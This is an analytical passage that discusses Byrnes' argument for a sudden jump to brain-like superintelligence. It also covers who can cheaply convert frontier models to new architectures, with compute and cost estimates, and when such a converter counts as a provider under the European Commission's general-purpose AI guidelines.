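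### A new kind of AI that inherits nothing

Some people expect a sudden jump for the opposite reason. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, eventually will. His evidence is that the brain's design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and that people developed farming, science and space travel with that same design.

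Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could reach human level from random weights on about one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. Each training run might take a couple of weeks. Once the approach was doing anything impressive, getting to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two calendar years. Tens of thousands of groups would then have enough hardware to train such a system.

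Old weights play no role in this scenario. In Byrnes' view, language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which brings them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but not far beyond it. A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would have to learn from scratch, but the same learning process that brought it to human level would also take it beyond that level. In the formula above, *k* would be around 1,000 or more, so inherited weights would save at most about a thousandth of a training run.

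Conversion works when the new architecture resembles the old one, but that resemblance makes a leap in capability less likely, because a design that can use a transformer's layers almost unchanged will probably also share most of their limits. An architecture that converts well could still bring a leap, but none of the conversions so far has done so.

One reply to Byrnes' view is that a weak version of any new approach usually comes before the complete one. Developers would run that early version on large clusters and combine it with language models, and it could automate much of AI research well before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Progress would then speed up with less of a sudden break. Byrnes answers that the new approach won't do anything language models can't do until it is nearly complete, because the obstacles to making it useful at all are the same as the obstacles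 to superintelligence.

Another reply is that a brain-like learner could also use imitation. It could then be trained by distillation, learning from a transformer's outputs even though it couldn't use the weights. This would give it a head start and make its progress through the human range more gradual. Byrnes doubts that such copying leads to anything new, since a person who hears a sentence they don't understand asks what it means rather than just repeating it. That seems right about people, but it doesn't show that a brain-like learner would do worse if it could also imitate. Go is also a less clear precedent than it looks, since programs took many years to go from amateur to champion level, and some of the strong ones along the way learned from human games.

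The compute estimate is the hardest part to assess, because the post doesn't defend it and describes existing simulations of the cortex as toy models with no practical use. The post also predicts that language models will remain an ordinary research tool, like a programming editor, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Byrnes allows that language models might discover the new algorithm themselves, and is mainly concerned with what happens after that.

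### Who can convert a frontier model cheaply

If Byrnes is right, access to existing models hardly matters. For conversion, it matters more than anything else.

The company that trained a model is best placed to convert it, because it has the weights, the original training data and the earlier checkpoints. The companies with the strongest models can therefore usually be the first to adopt a promising new design when it becomes public.

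Developers without access to proprietary weights can convert only open-weight models, and the best of those are a little behind the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap may be wider on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

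What would it cost to convert a model of that size? Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and a recovery run of a trillion tokens, like Ant's for Ring-linear, would take

$$6\times104\cdot10^{9}\times10^{12}\approx 6.2\cdot10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

The European Commission's guidelines assume that an H100 GPU has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half of that in practice. At that rate, the job takes about 350,000 GPU hours, or roughly two weeks on 1,000 GPUs, and costs about $1.4 million at $4 per GPU hour. A minimal distillation on 700 million tokens would take only a few hundred GPU hours at the same rate. Both estimates are optimistic, because a model with almost three trillion parameters needs many GPUs just to hold its weights, and those GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data. Even so, a well-funded start-up could afford the longer run.

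Conversion might not bring much further gain, however. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which is already a hybrid, so it already has the most obvious saving. A further jump would need an architecture that improves on today's hybrids by about as much as they improved on transformers.

People who can only send prompts to a closed model are in the weakest position, because they have to find a student model elsewhere and can usually train it only on the closed model's text. Even when a teacher's probabilities are available, the student has to suit the teacher. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a 2.5-billion-parameter model for phones and other devices, concludes that on-policy distillation works well only if the student and teacher first become similar in structure and in the kind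 of text they produce. Training on a closed model's text can improve a student a lot, but it can't give the student the compute already spent on training the closed model.

If a model's weights leaked or were stolen, whoever obtained them could immediately use almost every conversion method available to the original developer. The security of the weights therefore limits who can benefit from a cheap conversion, perhaps more than the cost of GPUs does.

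### When a converter becomes a provider under EU law

A company that converts someone else's model and sells it in the European Union may also take on legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of the new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

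Ling 2.6 illustrates the rule, though the rule doesn't apply to Ant. The European Commission treats everything the original provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it would count Ling 2.6 as a later stage of Ling 2.0 as long as Ant does the work.

Suppose, though, that an independent company had done the same. The whole programme used about 59% of the compute of the original pre-training, so the company would become a provider. If it had stopped after the migration, at perhaps 2.5%, it would not. With 63 billion active parameters, the dividing line is at

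$$\frac{6.1\cdot10^{24}/3}{6\times63\cdot10^{9}}\approx 5.4\cdot10^{12}\ \text{tokens}$$

A company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The lower threshold is much stricter for a large model. Given Ling's active parameters, training would reach it after only about 88 billion tokens, probably fewer than the migration took. Anyone converting Ling can avoid this threshold, because Ant has published enough to estimate the original compute.

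The duties also depend on the original model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they ordinarily cover only the modification, so the company has to document its changes and the new training data. If the original model carries systemic risk and the modification passes the threshold, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the converted model's risks. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2, 2026 its enforcement has included fines.

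The rule measures compute because the European Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. RADLADS replaced all the softmax attention in a 72-billion-parameter model with about 0.005% of the original compute. Conversion that takes so little compute doesn't fit the Commission's expectation well. If a similar procedure made a frontier model ten times cheaper to run without much loss, many more people could afford its most demanding uses, but the company that converted it would still be thousands of times below the threshold. The guidelines could still cover such a case, because the one-third figure is indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
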